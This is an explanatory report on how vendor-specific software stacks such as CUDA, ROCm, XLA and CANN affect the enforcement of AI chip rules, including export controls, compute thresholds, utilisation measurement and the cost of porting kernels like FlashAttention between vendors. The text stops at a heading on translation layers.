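# How hardware-specific software affects the enforcement of rules on AI chips

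## Chip-based rules and the software between a model and a chip

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that AI systems need. It mainly targets AI chips, which are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei Ascends. Governments restrict where these chips may go and attach legal duties to models trained with a great deal of computation. Researchers have also proposed ways to check what a chip is doing and to limit it from within. A model runs on a chip through a software stack (framework, libraries, kernels, compiler, driver and firmware), most of which vendors and developers write for one make of hardware. That software affects how fast a chip works, what an inspector can measure and how easily a developer can change vendor, so it also affects how well the rules can be enforced.

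### Why governments regulate chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make computing power a workable target for rules. Large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Chips are physical objects, so a supplier can withhold them, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or a trained model. Computing power comes in units that people can count, and only a few firms can make the chips.

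Training an AI model can take thousands of chips even outside the largest laboratories. One stage of training for Reflection AI's first open-weight model occupied about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for four weeks, according to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A few companies dominate the supply of such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines for them, and that three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the high-bandwidth memory. They conclude that authorities could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre and, in the worst case, halt production.

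Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company but identified the facilities for only 15% of them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more. Satellite images reliably show sites above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

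The claim that computing power is easy to measure and verify deserves the most suspicion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Measuring what chips have computed is harder than counting them in a warehouse because it requires trusting some of the software involved.

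### Four kinds of measure

Export controls restrict who may buy a chip. The US Bureau of Industry and Security introduced its restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised them a year later. The restrictions apply to chips based on performance scores such as total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's peak speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. Ansari points out that the controls rely on the ability to check the end user after the sale, spot diversion through third countries, and stop a restricted buyer from renting equivalent chips in the cloud, but don't provide the means to do so.

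Compute thresholds impose duties on a model's developer once training exceeds a set number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also imposed reporting duties until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that many model-based thresholds failed to anticipate reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from training after the initial run. He also argues that rules for firms would stay suitable for longer than rules for models.

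Verification of use means checking a claim about what chips did. A verifier, such as a regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner, could rerun part of a declared training run and compare the results. It could also read telemetry, the measurements of power, memory use and activity that a chip or its driver reports. The kind of control regime Koopmanschap and Barten describe would combine these methods with inspectors, cameras and outside measurements of power and network traffic.

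The remaining kind of measure puts the control inside the chip or the software that operates it. Proposals include firmware that does not run without a current licence, a meter that counts operations and halts them at a cap, and attestation, in which the chip signs a cryptographic statement about its identity or state. The software stack is itself the enforcement tool, so anyone who can change the software may be able to change the control.

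### One attention layer on its way to the chip

A single operation shows what each layer of the stack contributes. Attention is the step in which a language model works out how much each piece of its input should influence the others. In mathematical form it is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V are matrices that the model computes from its input (queries, keys and values) and d is the length of one query. The work consists of two matrix multiplications with a softmax between them, a function that turns raw scores into weights that add up to one.

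A developer who works in PyTorch, the leading open-source framework, writes attention as one function call, which can stay the same whichever vendor made the chip. PyTorch's reference page for the function, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, gives equivalent ordinary code and explains that the framework tries to select the fastest available implementation for the inputs at run time. The options include a plain mathematical version, FlashAttention, a memory-efficient version and one from Nvidia's cuDNN library. According to the page, the function can use optimised kernels on the CUDA backend, the part of PyTorch for Nvidia's platform, but uses PyTorch's own implementation on all other backends. The page also warns that the output may differ with the kernel, because fused kernels combine floating-point steps differently. A verifier who wants to reproduce a result would have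 to know which kernel ran.

cuDNN is Nvidia's library of ready-made operations, tuned by its engineers. If the framework selects it, the fast path still depends on which Nvidia chip is in the machine. Nvidia's *Attention* page specifies the FlashAttention-2 algorithm and lists the supported hardware. The operation needs an Ampere chip or newer. It accepts 8-bit numbers on Hopper and data-centre Blackwell chips, but only 16-bit formats on Ampere and consumer Blackwell cards.

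The chip runs the library's operation as a kernel, a small program. A matrix kernel cuts its output into rectangular tiles, assigns the tiles to groups of threads and feeds the numbers to Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole tiles in a single instruction. On Nvidia's H100, each multiprocessor can perform 4,096 16-bit operations per clock cycle on its Tensor Cores and 256 32-bit operations on its ordinary cores, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026). A kernel that doesn't use the Tensor Cores therefore leaves most of the chip's computing capacity idle. Nvidia's libraries choose different tile sizes for different chips and number formats, which is one reason good kernels are so specific to their hardware.

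Programmers usually write kernels in a language such as C++, which a compiler turns into instructions. According to Nvidia's *The CUDA platform*, the compiler first produces PTX, an intermediate instruction set for Nvidia GPUs, and then a binary for a particular chip version. Both are specific to Nvidia. A binary compiled for version 8.6 will run on version 8.9 but will not load on version 9.0. Later software can, however, translate PTX for chips that did not exist when the developer shipped the program.

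The driver, the program on the host computer that handles every use of the GPU, does that later translation. Nvidia likens it to the GPU's operating system. For the attention layer, the driver picks the best matching binary from the package, or compiles the PTX if none fits, and loads the kernel onto the chip. It also provides the interface that the software above it uses to reserve memory and start work.

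On recent Nvidia GPUs, firmware runs on a small separate processor, the GPU System Processor, which handles start-up and management tasks that the driver used to perform. The firmware does none of the attention arithmetic. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* says that the firmware files come with the driver and that GPUs of the Turing generation and later use them by default. It also gives the setting that makes the driver run without them, at least in the driver version it covers (575.64). The setting matters little for running a model, but anyone who hopes to put a licence check in firmware would want to know who controls it.

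For regulation, it matters that the line of PyTorch can run on another vendor's chip but the PTX and the binaries beneath it cannot. It also matters where a control is placed. The developer's code shows plainly that the job is to train a language model, but the developer can edit that code at will. The driver and firmware, which the vendor supplies, are more promising places for a control, but they mostly receive matrix multiplications with little to indicate their purpose.

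### The main stacks

Four stacks recur in debates about AI chips, and their layers correspond only roughly.

- CUDA is Nvidia's proprietary platform of compilers, libraries and programming tools. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) puts Nvidia at roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of installed computing capacity.
- ROCm is AMD's counterpart, which AMD's *What is ROCm?* (2026) describes as mostly open source. It includes the HIP programming language and a tool that translates CUDA source code into HIP.
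- XLA is a compiler that began inside Google's TensorFlow project and serves Google's TPUs, among other chips. According to OpenXLA's *XLA architecture*, it takes a model's graph of operations from PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX and generates machine instructions for different kinds of hardware.
- CANN is Huawei's platform for Ascend chips. Huawei's *CANN Commercial Edition* lists support for PyTorch, TensorFlow and Huawei's own MindSpore, along with a kernel language called Ascend C. The layers in Huawei's diagram of the platform run from a framework adapter down to a driver, much as Nvidia's do.

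### Utilisation

Vendors advertise a chip's peak arithmetic rate. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves, and engineers usually report it as model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines it as

MFU = (tokens processed per second × FLOP required per token) / peak FLOP per second

where a token is a short piece of text and the peak is the one for the number format in use. An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so for a cluster of 10,000 of them:

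- at 20% utilisation, 10,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.20 ≈ 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about 59 days;
- at 40% utilisation, the rate is about 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and the same total takes about 29 days.

An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could misestimate the run's compute by a factor of two, and so misjudge whether it had crossed the EU's threshold. These utilisation percentages are realistic. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, found average training utilisation of about 20% over two weeks on a group of the company's own clusters, where 35–50% would count as healthy. Operators usually close that gap with better software.

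A weakness of MFU for regulatory purposes is that its numerator comes from a formula in the developer's software. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 GPUs that reported 54% utilisation when the chips' own counters showed 26%, because the framework's formula had unintentionally mishandled part of the model's design. Their alternative multiplies the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. Across 608 training jobs, it correlated with reported MFU at 0.78. This alternative is useful, but it measures something somewhat different from MFU because the counters register all work on the Tensor Cores, including repeated calculations that MFU normally leaves out.

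### What makes a rule enforceable

Ball describes governing as setting rules for the use of systems and resources, together with the work of enforcing them, settling disputes over how they apply and holding violators to account. For a rule about chips, much of that work reduces to three tests.

1. Coverage: can regulators state what the rule covers, precisely enough to sort real chips and real training runs?
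2. Detection: can anyone find out about a breach?
3. Action: can someone with the authority and the technical means respond to it?

A rule can be strong in one respect and weak in another. The EU threshold is a definite number, so it looks clear which models it covers, but detecting that a model has crossed it depends largely on the developer's own report. An export authority can refuse a licence before a sale, but has far less power over the chip once it is abroad. Even a definite threshold can still be misread. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) gave the EU threshold as a number of operations per second, when it is the total number of operations for the whole training run.

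The same paper raises harder questions about detection and action: who the verifiers would be, how they would protect what they learn, and whether a government could compel a company to open up a mechanism on its chips. It concludes that the main constraint is political rather than technological. That looks optimistic, at least for treaties, because Ansari's review of 20 hardware mechanisms found that the tools a treaty would need most, such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs of training, were also the least mature. Ansari's review is more recent and more technical, so it should carry more weight on what engineers can build, but the legal obstacles remain.

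Software affects all three tests, largely through lock-in, which is dependence on one vendor because moving existing code elsewhere takes time or money, or reduces performance. Lock-in could strengthen controls on chips by making substitutes less useful, but it could also weaken them over time by giving the excluded country a reason to build its own stack. It could help a verifier by leaving fewer kinds of system to understand, but it could also make the verifier dependent on one vendor's tools and measurements. It is also unclear whether a rule written around particular types of chip can keep working once the chips, number formats and programming tools have changed.

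## How code becomes tied to one vendor's chips

A developer who leaves Nvidia has to replace four things. The kernels use instructions that other chips lack. The libraries of ready-made operations run only on Nvidia hardware. The software that moves data between chips relies on Nvidia's own links. The fourth is the experience engineers have gained over years of using Nvidia's platform, including its tools for finding out why a program is slow or wrong. Some of this lock-in will probably last longer than the rest, because a few experts can rewrite a kernel, but a community of experienced users takes many years to grow.

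Nvidia's position depends on its software as well as its hardware. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, compared the fastest data-centre GPUs from Nvidia, AMD and Intel year by year. They found that Nvidia's performance lead was narrowing, but not enough to cause a major shift in the market. Their comparison leaves out CUDA and its libraries, which they consider generally as important as the hardware.

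### From source code to machine code

A CUDA program is usually a C++ file that mixes ordinary code for the host computer with kernels for the GPU. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* gives the example of a small kernel that adds two lists of numbers, in which each GPU thread calculates its position in the lists, adds one pair of numbers and stops. Nvidia's compiler, NVCC, passes the ordinary code to a standard C++ compiler and turns the kernel into PTX. An assembler called ptxas then converts the PTX into a binary for one version of the hardware. Nvidia identifies these versions by compute capability, a number that is 8.0 for the A100, 9.0 for the Hopper generation and 10.0 for the B200, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation.

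The code can run on fewer chips after each step:

| Form of the code | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| CUDA C++ source | Nvidia GPUs that the compiler still supports; other vendors' chips only after translation |
| Ordinary PTX for 7.0 | Nvidia GPUs of version 7.0 or higher, including later releases |
| Ordinary binary for 8.6 | Nvidia GPUs of version 8.6 or a higher 8.x |
| PTX or binary for 9.0 with architecture-specific features | Nvidia GPUs of version 9.0 only |

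Code becomes firmly tied to Nvidia's chips when the compiler turns it into PTX, Nvidia's intermediate language. CUDA source code also assumes Nvidia's platform, but it is close enough to standard C++ for tools to translate much of it. Compiling in two stages does not in itself tie code to one vendor. Clang, a popular C++ compiler, also uses an intermediate language, but that language, unlike PTX, can be compiled for any processor with a suitable back end.

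If a package contains no PTX for the driver to compile, its GPU code can fail to run on a newer chip. Nvidia's engineers built a test program that contained only a binary for version 7.5 and ran it on a version 8.9 card. The program printed the card's name and finished normally, but the kernel never started, so the line that the GPU should have printed was missing. The same program worked when the package included PTX.

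This arrangement lets a program from 2018 run on a Blackwell card in 2025, but new code doesn't always run on old chips. PTX also has its own language version, which determines which drivers can load it. Kjeka (2026), in *Raising the baseline for the `nvptx64-nvidia-cuda` target*, announced that the compiler for the Rust programming language would stop producing PTX for GPUs below version 7.0 and for drivers older than CUDA 11 in July 2026. Routine decisions by toolmakers would therefore deprive a country that can't buy new chips of some new software, though slowly, since GPU version 7.0 dates from 2017.

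### Features that last one generation

Until Hopper, PTX for an older Nvidia GPU would run on any newer one. Hopper introduced a small set of features, mostly for its Tensor Cores, that Nvidia doesn't promise to keep in later GPUs. A developer requests them by adding the letter "a" to the compile target, as in "sm_90a". The resulting code runs only on GPUs with compute capability 9.0, and the driver can't recompile the PTX for any others.

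Nvidia's *Compute Capabilities* explains that these features speed up specialised operations that may change significantly in later generations or that some classes of chip don't need. Tensor Cores have changed a great deal. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first ones, in 2017, multiplied four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers. Later ones take larger matrices and more number formats, including 4-bit formats from 2024.

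With Blackwell, Nvidia introduced a compromise, a target marked "f" that covers the features shared by a family of chips. Code for "compute_100f" runs on chip versions 10.0, 10.3 and 10.7, while code for "compute_100a" runs only on 10.0. Nvidia's *CUDA Toolkit 13.4 Adds Windows on Arm Support* lists Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as version 10.7, so family-level Blackwell code should run on Rubin, but code for the exact Blackwell version should not.

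Chips that share a generation name may not be compatible either. Consumer Blackwell cards such as the RTX 5090 are version 12.0 and belong to a different family from the data-centre chips. *MpFA* (2026), a paper on attention kernels, explains that the data-centre chips have their own on-chip memory for Tensor Core results and their own multiplication instruction. Kernels for the consumer cards can't make full use of these features.

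Most developers never choose one of these targets. Nvidia advises them to use the Tensor Cores through its libraries, which already contain versions of the code for different chips. So only a fairly small number of kernels contain generation-specific code, but these include the kernels for matrix operations, which account for most of the arithmetic in an AI model.

### FlashAttention and its rewrites

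Attention is a good example, because researchers have rewritten one algorithm for it three times in about four years. In the standard method, the first matrix multiplication produces a score for every pair of tokens. A text of 32,768 tokens produces about 1.07 billion scores, which take up 2.1 gigabytes in a 16-bit format for each of a model's many attention heads. The fast memory in each multiprocessor of an H100 or B200 holds only 228 kilobytes, so a simple implementation writes the scores to the large memory outside the processor and reads them back for the next step. As a result, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data.

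FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the same mathematical result without ever storing the full set of scores. It divides the queries, keys and values into tiles that fit in the fast memory. The difficulty is the softmax, which needs the sum over a whole row when the chip has seen only part of it. The algorithm gets around this with running totals:

1. Load a tile of queries, and set the running sum ℓ and the output O to zero for each row.
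2. Load the next tile of keys and values, and compute the scores s for that tile.
3. Update the highest score so far from m to m′, the larger of m and the highest new score.
4. Rescale the old totals and add the new terms: ℓ′ = e^(m − m′) ℓ + Σ e^(s − m′) and O′ = e^(m − m′) O + Σ e^(s − m′) v, where v is the value that belongs to each score.
5. After the last tile, divide O by ℓ.

Suppose one row has the scores 1 and 3 in its first tile and 5 in its second. After the first tile, the maximum m is 3 and the sum ℓ is e⁻² + 1 ≈ 1.135. The second tile raises the maximum to 5, so the algorithm multiplies 1.135 by e⁻² and adds 1, which gives about 1.154. Computing e⁻⁴ + e⁻² + 1 directly gives the same number. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, FlashAttention ran two to three times as fast as PyTorch's standard implementation.

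Any chip with a small fast memory and a large slow one could use the same method, because none of this arithmetic is specific to Nvidia. The hardware determines how large the tiles should be, how to share them among threads and which instructions to use. Each later version of FlashAttention changed some of these choices.

Version 2 also divided the work along the length of the text, which kept more of the GPU busy. Version 3 was written for Hopper, which can move data and multiply matrices at the same time, so version 3 has some groups of threads fetch data while others compute. It also added 8-bit arithmetic.

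Version 4 is for Blackwell, where Nvidia had doubled the speed of the Tensor Cores but left some other parts of the chip as they were. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention-4*, calculated the effect for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with 128 numbers in each:

- The two matrix multiplications take 4 × 128³ operations. A B200 multiprocessor performs 8,192 of these per clock cycle, so they need 1,024 cycles.
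- The softmax takes 128² exponentials. The unit that computes them manages 16 per cycle, so they also need 1,024 cycles.

Hopper's Tensor Cores run at half that rate, so the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, while the exponentials would still take 1,024. The exponentials can therefore finish while the multiplications are still running. On the B200 both take the same time, and any gap in the schedule leaves the Tensor Cores idle.

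Zadouri and colleagues rearranged the schedule and moved some of the exponentials to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units. They split 2ˣ into a whole-number power, which needs only a shift of bits, and a fractional power, which they approximated with a polynomial. After rounding to 16 bits, the largest relative error with a cubic polynomial was 0.00390, compared with 0.00389 for the dedicated unit. They also skipped rescaling steps that made no practical difference. The kernel reached 1,613 trillion operations per second, or 71% of the B200's peak. It was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN library and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version in Triton, a higher-level language for writing kernels.

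FlashAttention-3 didn't run on Blackwell's data-centre chips because they lack the Hopper instruction it relies on, as PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* explains. Swapping in Blackwell's new instructions would probably not have been enough to match version 4. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated a B200 running a version 3 adapted in this way, and it was still slower than version 4. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the study had no B200 measurements of its own and could check its simulator only against the published version 4 results. Its explanation that Blackwell works best with larger blocks of work and more separation between the stages is plausible, though.

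Even version 4 of FlashAttention suits some Blackwell chips better than others. Nvidia doubled the speed of the exponential unit on the later B300 and GB300, which relieves one of the bottlenecks that version 4 was written to avoid. Researchers are also still rewriting the code for the B200. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reported an average gain of 7.3% over version 4 across 24 test cases, although one common type of calculation became 1.5% slower.

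PyTorch's developers have measured how much slower portable attention code runs than specialised code. Their FlexAttention tool lets researchers describe a new form of attention in a few lines of Python, then generates a kernel from that description. At the tool's launch, the generated Triton code ran at roughly 80% of the speed of FlashAttention-3 on Hopper. Both have since become faster, but the ratio has fallen to about 60%. On a Blackwell GB200, switching FlexAttention from Triton to FlashAttention-4 made the forward calculation 1.6 to 3.2 times as fast for standard forms of attention. The Triton version is slower but runs on a much wider range of hardware.

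These gaps matter for any rule that scores a chip by its peak arithmetic rate, because a B200 gets the same score whether or not anyone has written a good attention kernel for it. A good kernel speeds up a whole training run less than it speeds up attention alone, because training also includes other operations.

### Libraries

Nvidia's libraries spare developers much of this upheaval. FlashAttention-3 didn't run on Blackwell GPUs when they arrived, but cuDNN soon had a fast attention routine that did. Developers who call a library can also gain speed just by upgrading it. CUDA 13.4 has a new routine for running totals that uses up to 92% of a Blackwell GPU's memory bandwidth, compared with about 50% before, and older chips fall back to other code. Relying on these libraries makes it easy to move from one Nvidia generation to the next but hard to leave Nvidia. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take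 On Nvidia's CUDA?*, notes that developers who give up CUDA usually have to rewrite large parts of their code and rely on less mature replacements, if there are any.

Missing routines were also the most common problem in an early attempt to measure portability. In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) tested three frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX) on Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. They listed every function in each framework and ranked them by how often they appeared in about 22 million Python files. From each framework they took the 20 most common functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After removing duplicates and functions they couldn't test, they had 63 functions for PyTorch, 65 for TensorFlow and 63 for JAX. They adapted the frameworks' own tests where possible, and ran the tests mainly on an Nvidia T4 and a third-generation TPU.

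| Framework | Complete or partial failures on GPU | Complete or partial failures on TPU |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

On TPUs, 11 of the 63 PyTorch functions failed completely and 17 failed only some of their tests. This result is behind the paper's best-known claim, that frameworks can lose over 40% of their key functions on other hardware, though "lose" is too strong a word for the partial failures. The 20 most common functions failed slightly more often than the whole sample. In TensorFlow and JAX, over 60% of failures occurred because nobody had written the necessary code for that chip. PyTorch had more trouble with number formats that the chip didn't support.

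Of the 43 PyTorch functions that Mince and colleagues could time on both chips, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. A sorting function went from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, about 6,000 times as long, while a common image-processing operation took only 1.5 times as long. These figures are a poor guide to how much slower a real training run would be. Each test was short, and the researchers averaged only three runs, so compiling code and moving data could account for much of the time. A long training run spreads that overhead over many steps. Mince and colleagues acknowledge that their tests differ from normal training in this respect.

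Google designed JAX with TPUs in mind, and 92% of its functions ran faster on the TPU than on the GPU, which shows that the TPU hardware itself was not the problem. Each framework performed best on the hardware it was built for. That finding will probably hold longer than the failure rates, which were measured on software versions from 2023 or earlier, such as PyTorch 1.12. The study tested no AMD or Huawei chips, so its results don't show how hard it would have been to move to either.

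More recent figures measure different things. PyTorch's results for FlexAttention suggest that the penalty for generic code has grown on Nvidia's newest chips, but they involve only one vendor. McMahon cites a report that DeepSeek engineers got up to 60% of an H100's performance from Huawei's Ascend 910C when running a finished model. That figure reflects differences in both hardware and software, so it doesn't show how much the 910C's performance could improve with better code.

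### Communication between chips

Large models need many chips, which constantly exchange results. In one common arrangement, each chip works on different examples, and the chips add up the changes they have calculated for the model before the next step. On Nvidia systems, a library called NCCL usually handles these exchanges. Within a rack, the data travels over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection between GPUs. A company that changes vendor has to replace this communication layer as well as the kernels, and make the replacement work across thousands of chips.

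In Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, a kernel can itself start a transfer to another GPU through NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. This lowers the overhead, but it puts NCCL calls inside the kernel, so an engineer who moves the kernel to another chip can't port its arithmetic and communication separately.

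The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800s and adapted its training software to that chip's communication limits. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia made it for the Chinese market after the export rules of October 2022. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 describes using custom PTX instructions. Ben Thompson, an analyst quoted in The Chip Letter's *Nvidia's PTX*, explains that the engineers programmed 20 of the 132 multiprocessors on each H800, about 15%, to manage communication between chips instead of doing the model's arithmetic. Thompson argues that DeepSeek could spare them because it had more arithmetic capacity than the flow of data allowed it to use.

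Thompson also writes that this was impossible in CUDA, so the engineers had to use the lower-level PTX. But PTX is part of CUDA, and Nvidia provides a library for using PTX instructions in C++ programs, so the engineers were still working within Nvidia's platform. Writing at this level made DeepSeek's code harder to move to other chips. Nvidia describes hand-written PTX as a last resort and warns that the gains may not carry over to its other GPU architectures. In this case, a rule meant to restrict China's access to computing power led a Chinese developer to write software tied more closely to Nvidia's hardware.

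Reserving the 20 multiprocessors also leaves only 112 of the H800's 132 for the model, so the chip could reach at most about 85% of its peak rate, even with no other losses.

### Engineers' skills and tools

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007, when most scientific computing ran on ordinary processors. McMahon describes how the company attracted users by making CUDA free, supporting it on gaming cards that many people already owned, and sending engineers to help scientists adapt their programs. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made neural networks popular in 2012, was developed using Nvidia GPUs and CUDA. Later developers could draw on a growing stock of code, documentation and answers to other people's questions.

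The most specialised skills are scarce. According to *AVO* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to search for faster code, improving FlashAttention-4 further requires deep knowledge of the hardware and repeated debugging and measurement. Nvidia is making some of this work easier. Zadouri and colleagues wrote version 4 in Nvidia's CuTe-DSL, a language embedded in Python, which cut compile times by a factor of 20 to 30 compared with the older C++ method. But learning CuTe-DSL makes engineers more productive specifically on Nvidia's chips.

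Debugging tools create a similar dependence. Nvidia's Nsight Systems can identify a chip that keeps delaying the others in a cluster by analysing the timing of their exchanges. Another Nvidia tool, Compute Sanitizer, finds kernels that read or write outside their allotted memory. An engineer who switches to another vendor's chips has to learn different tools while dealing with unfamiliar faults.

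Early accounts suggest that Huawei's chips have been harder to program than Nvidia's. McMahon quotes an intern who spent six months working with Huawei's Ascend 910B and called it "a road full of pitfalls". The intern could rarely find solutions online and sometimes needed help from Huawei's own engineers. Huawei's developer forums had few recent posts, while Nvidia's were busy. The research firm SemiAnalysis, by contrast, tested training on Nvidia's H100 and H200 and reported no Nvidia-specific bugs. These accounts are weak evidence about Huawei's software today, because they are individual reports, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and people with problems are more likely to write about them.

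Huawei has responded by sending engineers to customers, much as Nvidia did in its early years. McMahon cites a Financial Times report that teams went to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help rewrite CUDA-based training code for CANN. McMahon expects progress to be slow but notes that even complaints on public forums can become useful, because the next engineer with the same problem may find an answer there.

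## What it takes to move a model to another vendor's chips

A trained model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which any system with enough memory can store. The hard part of moving a model is replacing its kernels, the programs that do arithmetic on those weights. Developers can rewrite the kernels by hand, convert their CUDA source code, run CUDA programs through a translation layer, write kernels in a portable language, or have an AI system write them. The later methods in this list generally save more labour, but none of them reliably gives good performance without further tuning.

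The amount of work also depends on the job. Inference means running a finished model. Pre-training builds a model from scratch on a huge body of text, and post-training refines it, for example so that it follows instructions. Inference needs the least software, and an open file format called ONNX makes it easier to move to other chips. McMahon explains that Huawei maintains software for running ONNX files on its Ascend chips, so a developer can train a model on Nvidia hardware, export it to ONNX and run it on Huawei's. However, some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly, and others need rewriting.

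Even a model's weights can cause problems if the new chip doesn't support their number format. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes moving a 284-billion-parameter Chinese model to AMD's older MI250 chips. The model stores a large share of its weights in a 4-bit format that the MI250 can't use for arithmetic, so the software has to unpack them during the calculation. This unpacking slows the model considerably, as do low utilisation on small batches and time spent synchronising the layers, so memory bandwidth alone doesn't explain the chip's speed.

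### Rewriting kernels by hand

A rewrite keeps the algorithm but replaces most of the code. The running totals in FlashAttention, for example, work on any chip, but engineers have to adapt the code that computes them to the new chip's circuits. Unlike an Nvidia GPU, Huawei's Ascend 950 has separate cores for matrix multiplication and for other work such as softmax, and each kind can run its own code (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*). An engineer moving an attention kernel from Nvidia has to divide the work between the two kinds of core and keep both busy.

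The code that transfers data between chips also has to be redesigned. DeepSeek's training software for V3 reserved part of each Nvidia chip for these transfers. Huawei's Ascend 950 has a dedicated engine for them, which leaves its arithmetic cores free, so copying DeepSeek's arrangement would waste part of the chip.

AMD's experience with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, shows how much performance depends on good kernels. When DeepSeek released the model in April 2026, AMD's MI355X could run it, but produced one or two tokens per second for each user. Some kernels were missing or broken, so the software fell back on generic PyTorch operations. The model's 4-bit weights didn't work either, so the testers used an 8-bit version. Within about a month, AMD's engineers had made the model run more than 100 times as fast, almost entirely by replacing the generic operations with proper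 kernels. At some settings, the MI355X was then faster than Nvidia's older H200.

A hundredfold gain is possible only when performance starts out very poor, so this case is not typical of a move away from Nvidia. AMD's own engineers also worked on the problem, whereas an ordinary customer would have had to wait for them. But the case does show that a chip can nominally support a model and still be useless for running it in practice. Over the same weeks, improvements to Nvidia's software alone raised the B200's output per megawatt by a factor of about 1.7 at one common setting.

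A badly adapted kernel can also give wrong answers without crashing. Shan and colleagues found an example in Nvidia's own inference library, TensorRT-LLM. One kernel was written for internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, as in the smaller V4-Flash, but V4 Pro's had 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that had caught the mismatch, and the default settings produced corrupted output for more than a week. Anyone who rewrites hundreds of kernels for a new chip has to test for errors like this one.

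The new code also needs maintenance. Huawei keeps torch_npu, the adapter that connects PyTorch to CANN, outside PyTorch's main code. A Huawei engineer acknowledged in 2024 that changes to PyTorch aren't automatically tested on chips supported this way. The popular inference program vLLM has a similar add-on for Ascend. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes it as a separate codebase that replaces substantial parts of the original. The add-on has only some of the CUDA version's features, and these vary by release.

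### Converting CUDA source code

AMD designed its HIP language to resemble CUDA so closely that a tool called HIPIFY can do much of the conversion from CUDA to HIP. One version of the tool replaces CUDA names in the text with HIP names, while the other analyses the code as a compiler would and handles complicated programs better. Both change "cudaMalloc", the command that reserves memory on an Nvidia GPU, to "hipMalloc", and replace calls to many of Nvidia's libraries with calls to AMD's equivalents.

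In the mid-2010s AMD used this method to move the roughly 55,000 lines of code in Caffe, then a popular neural network framework. AMD said that 99.6% of the lines either needed no change or converted automatically, and that one developer fixed the rest in less than a week. However, AMD chose the project and reported the result itself, and the work predates Tensor Cores. Today's most important kernels depend far more on the details of one chip than Caffe's code did.

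HIPIFY can't convert hand-written PTX, and it doesn't remove a program's assumptions about the hardware. Nvidia GPUs, for instance, run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's data-centre chips use groups of 64. Suppose a kernel adds up one number from each thread in a group by combining them in pairs. Five rounds reduce 32 numbers to one, but 64 numbers only to two. The converted program would compile and run but give the wrong total until someone added a sixth round.

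Converted kernels also keep tile sizes that a programmer chose for Nvidia's memory, so they often need retuning. This makes HIPIFY most useful for the large amount of ordinary code around the critical kernels. It can't help with Huawei's chips, because it produces only HIP code. But the Ascend 950 supports a CUDA-like style of programming, in which each thread follows its own instructions, and this could make similar tools easier to build for Huawei.

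### Translation layers and Nvidia's licence

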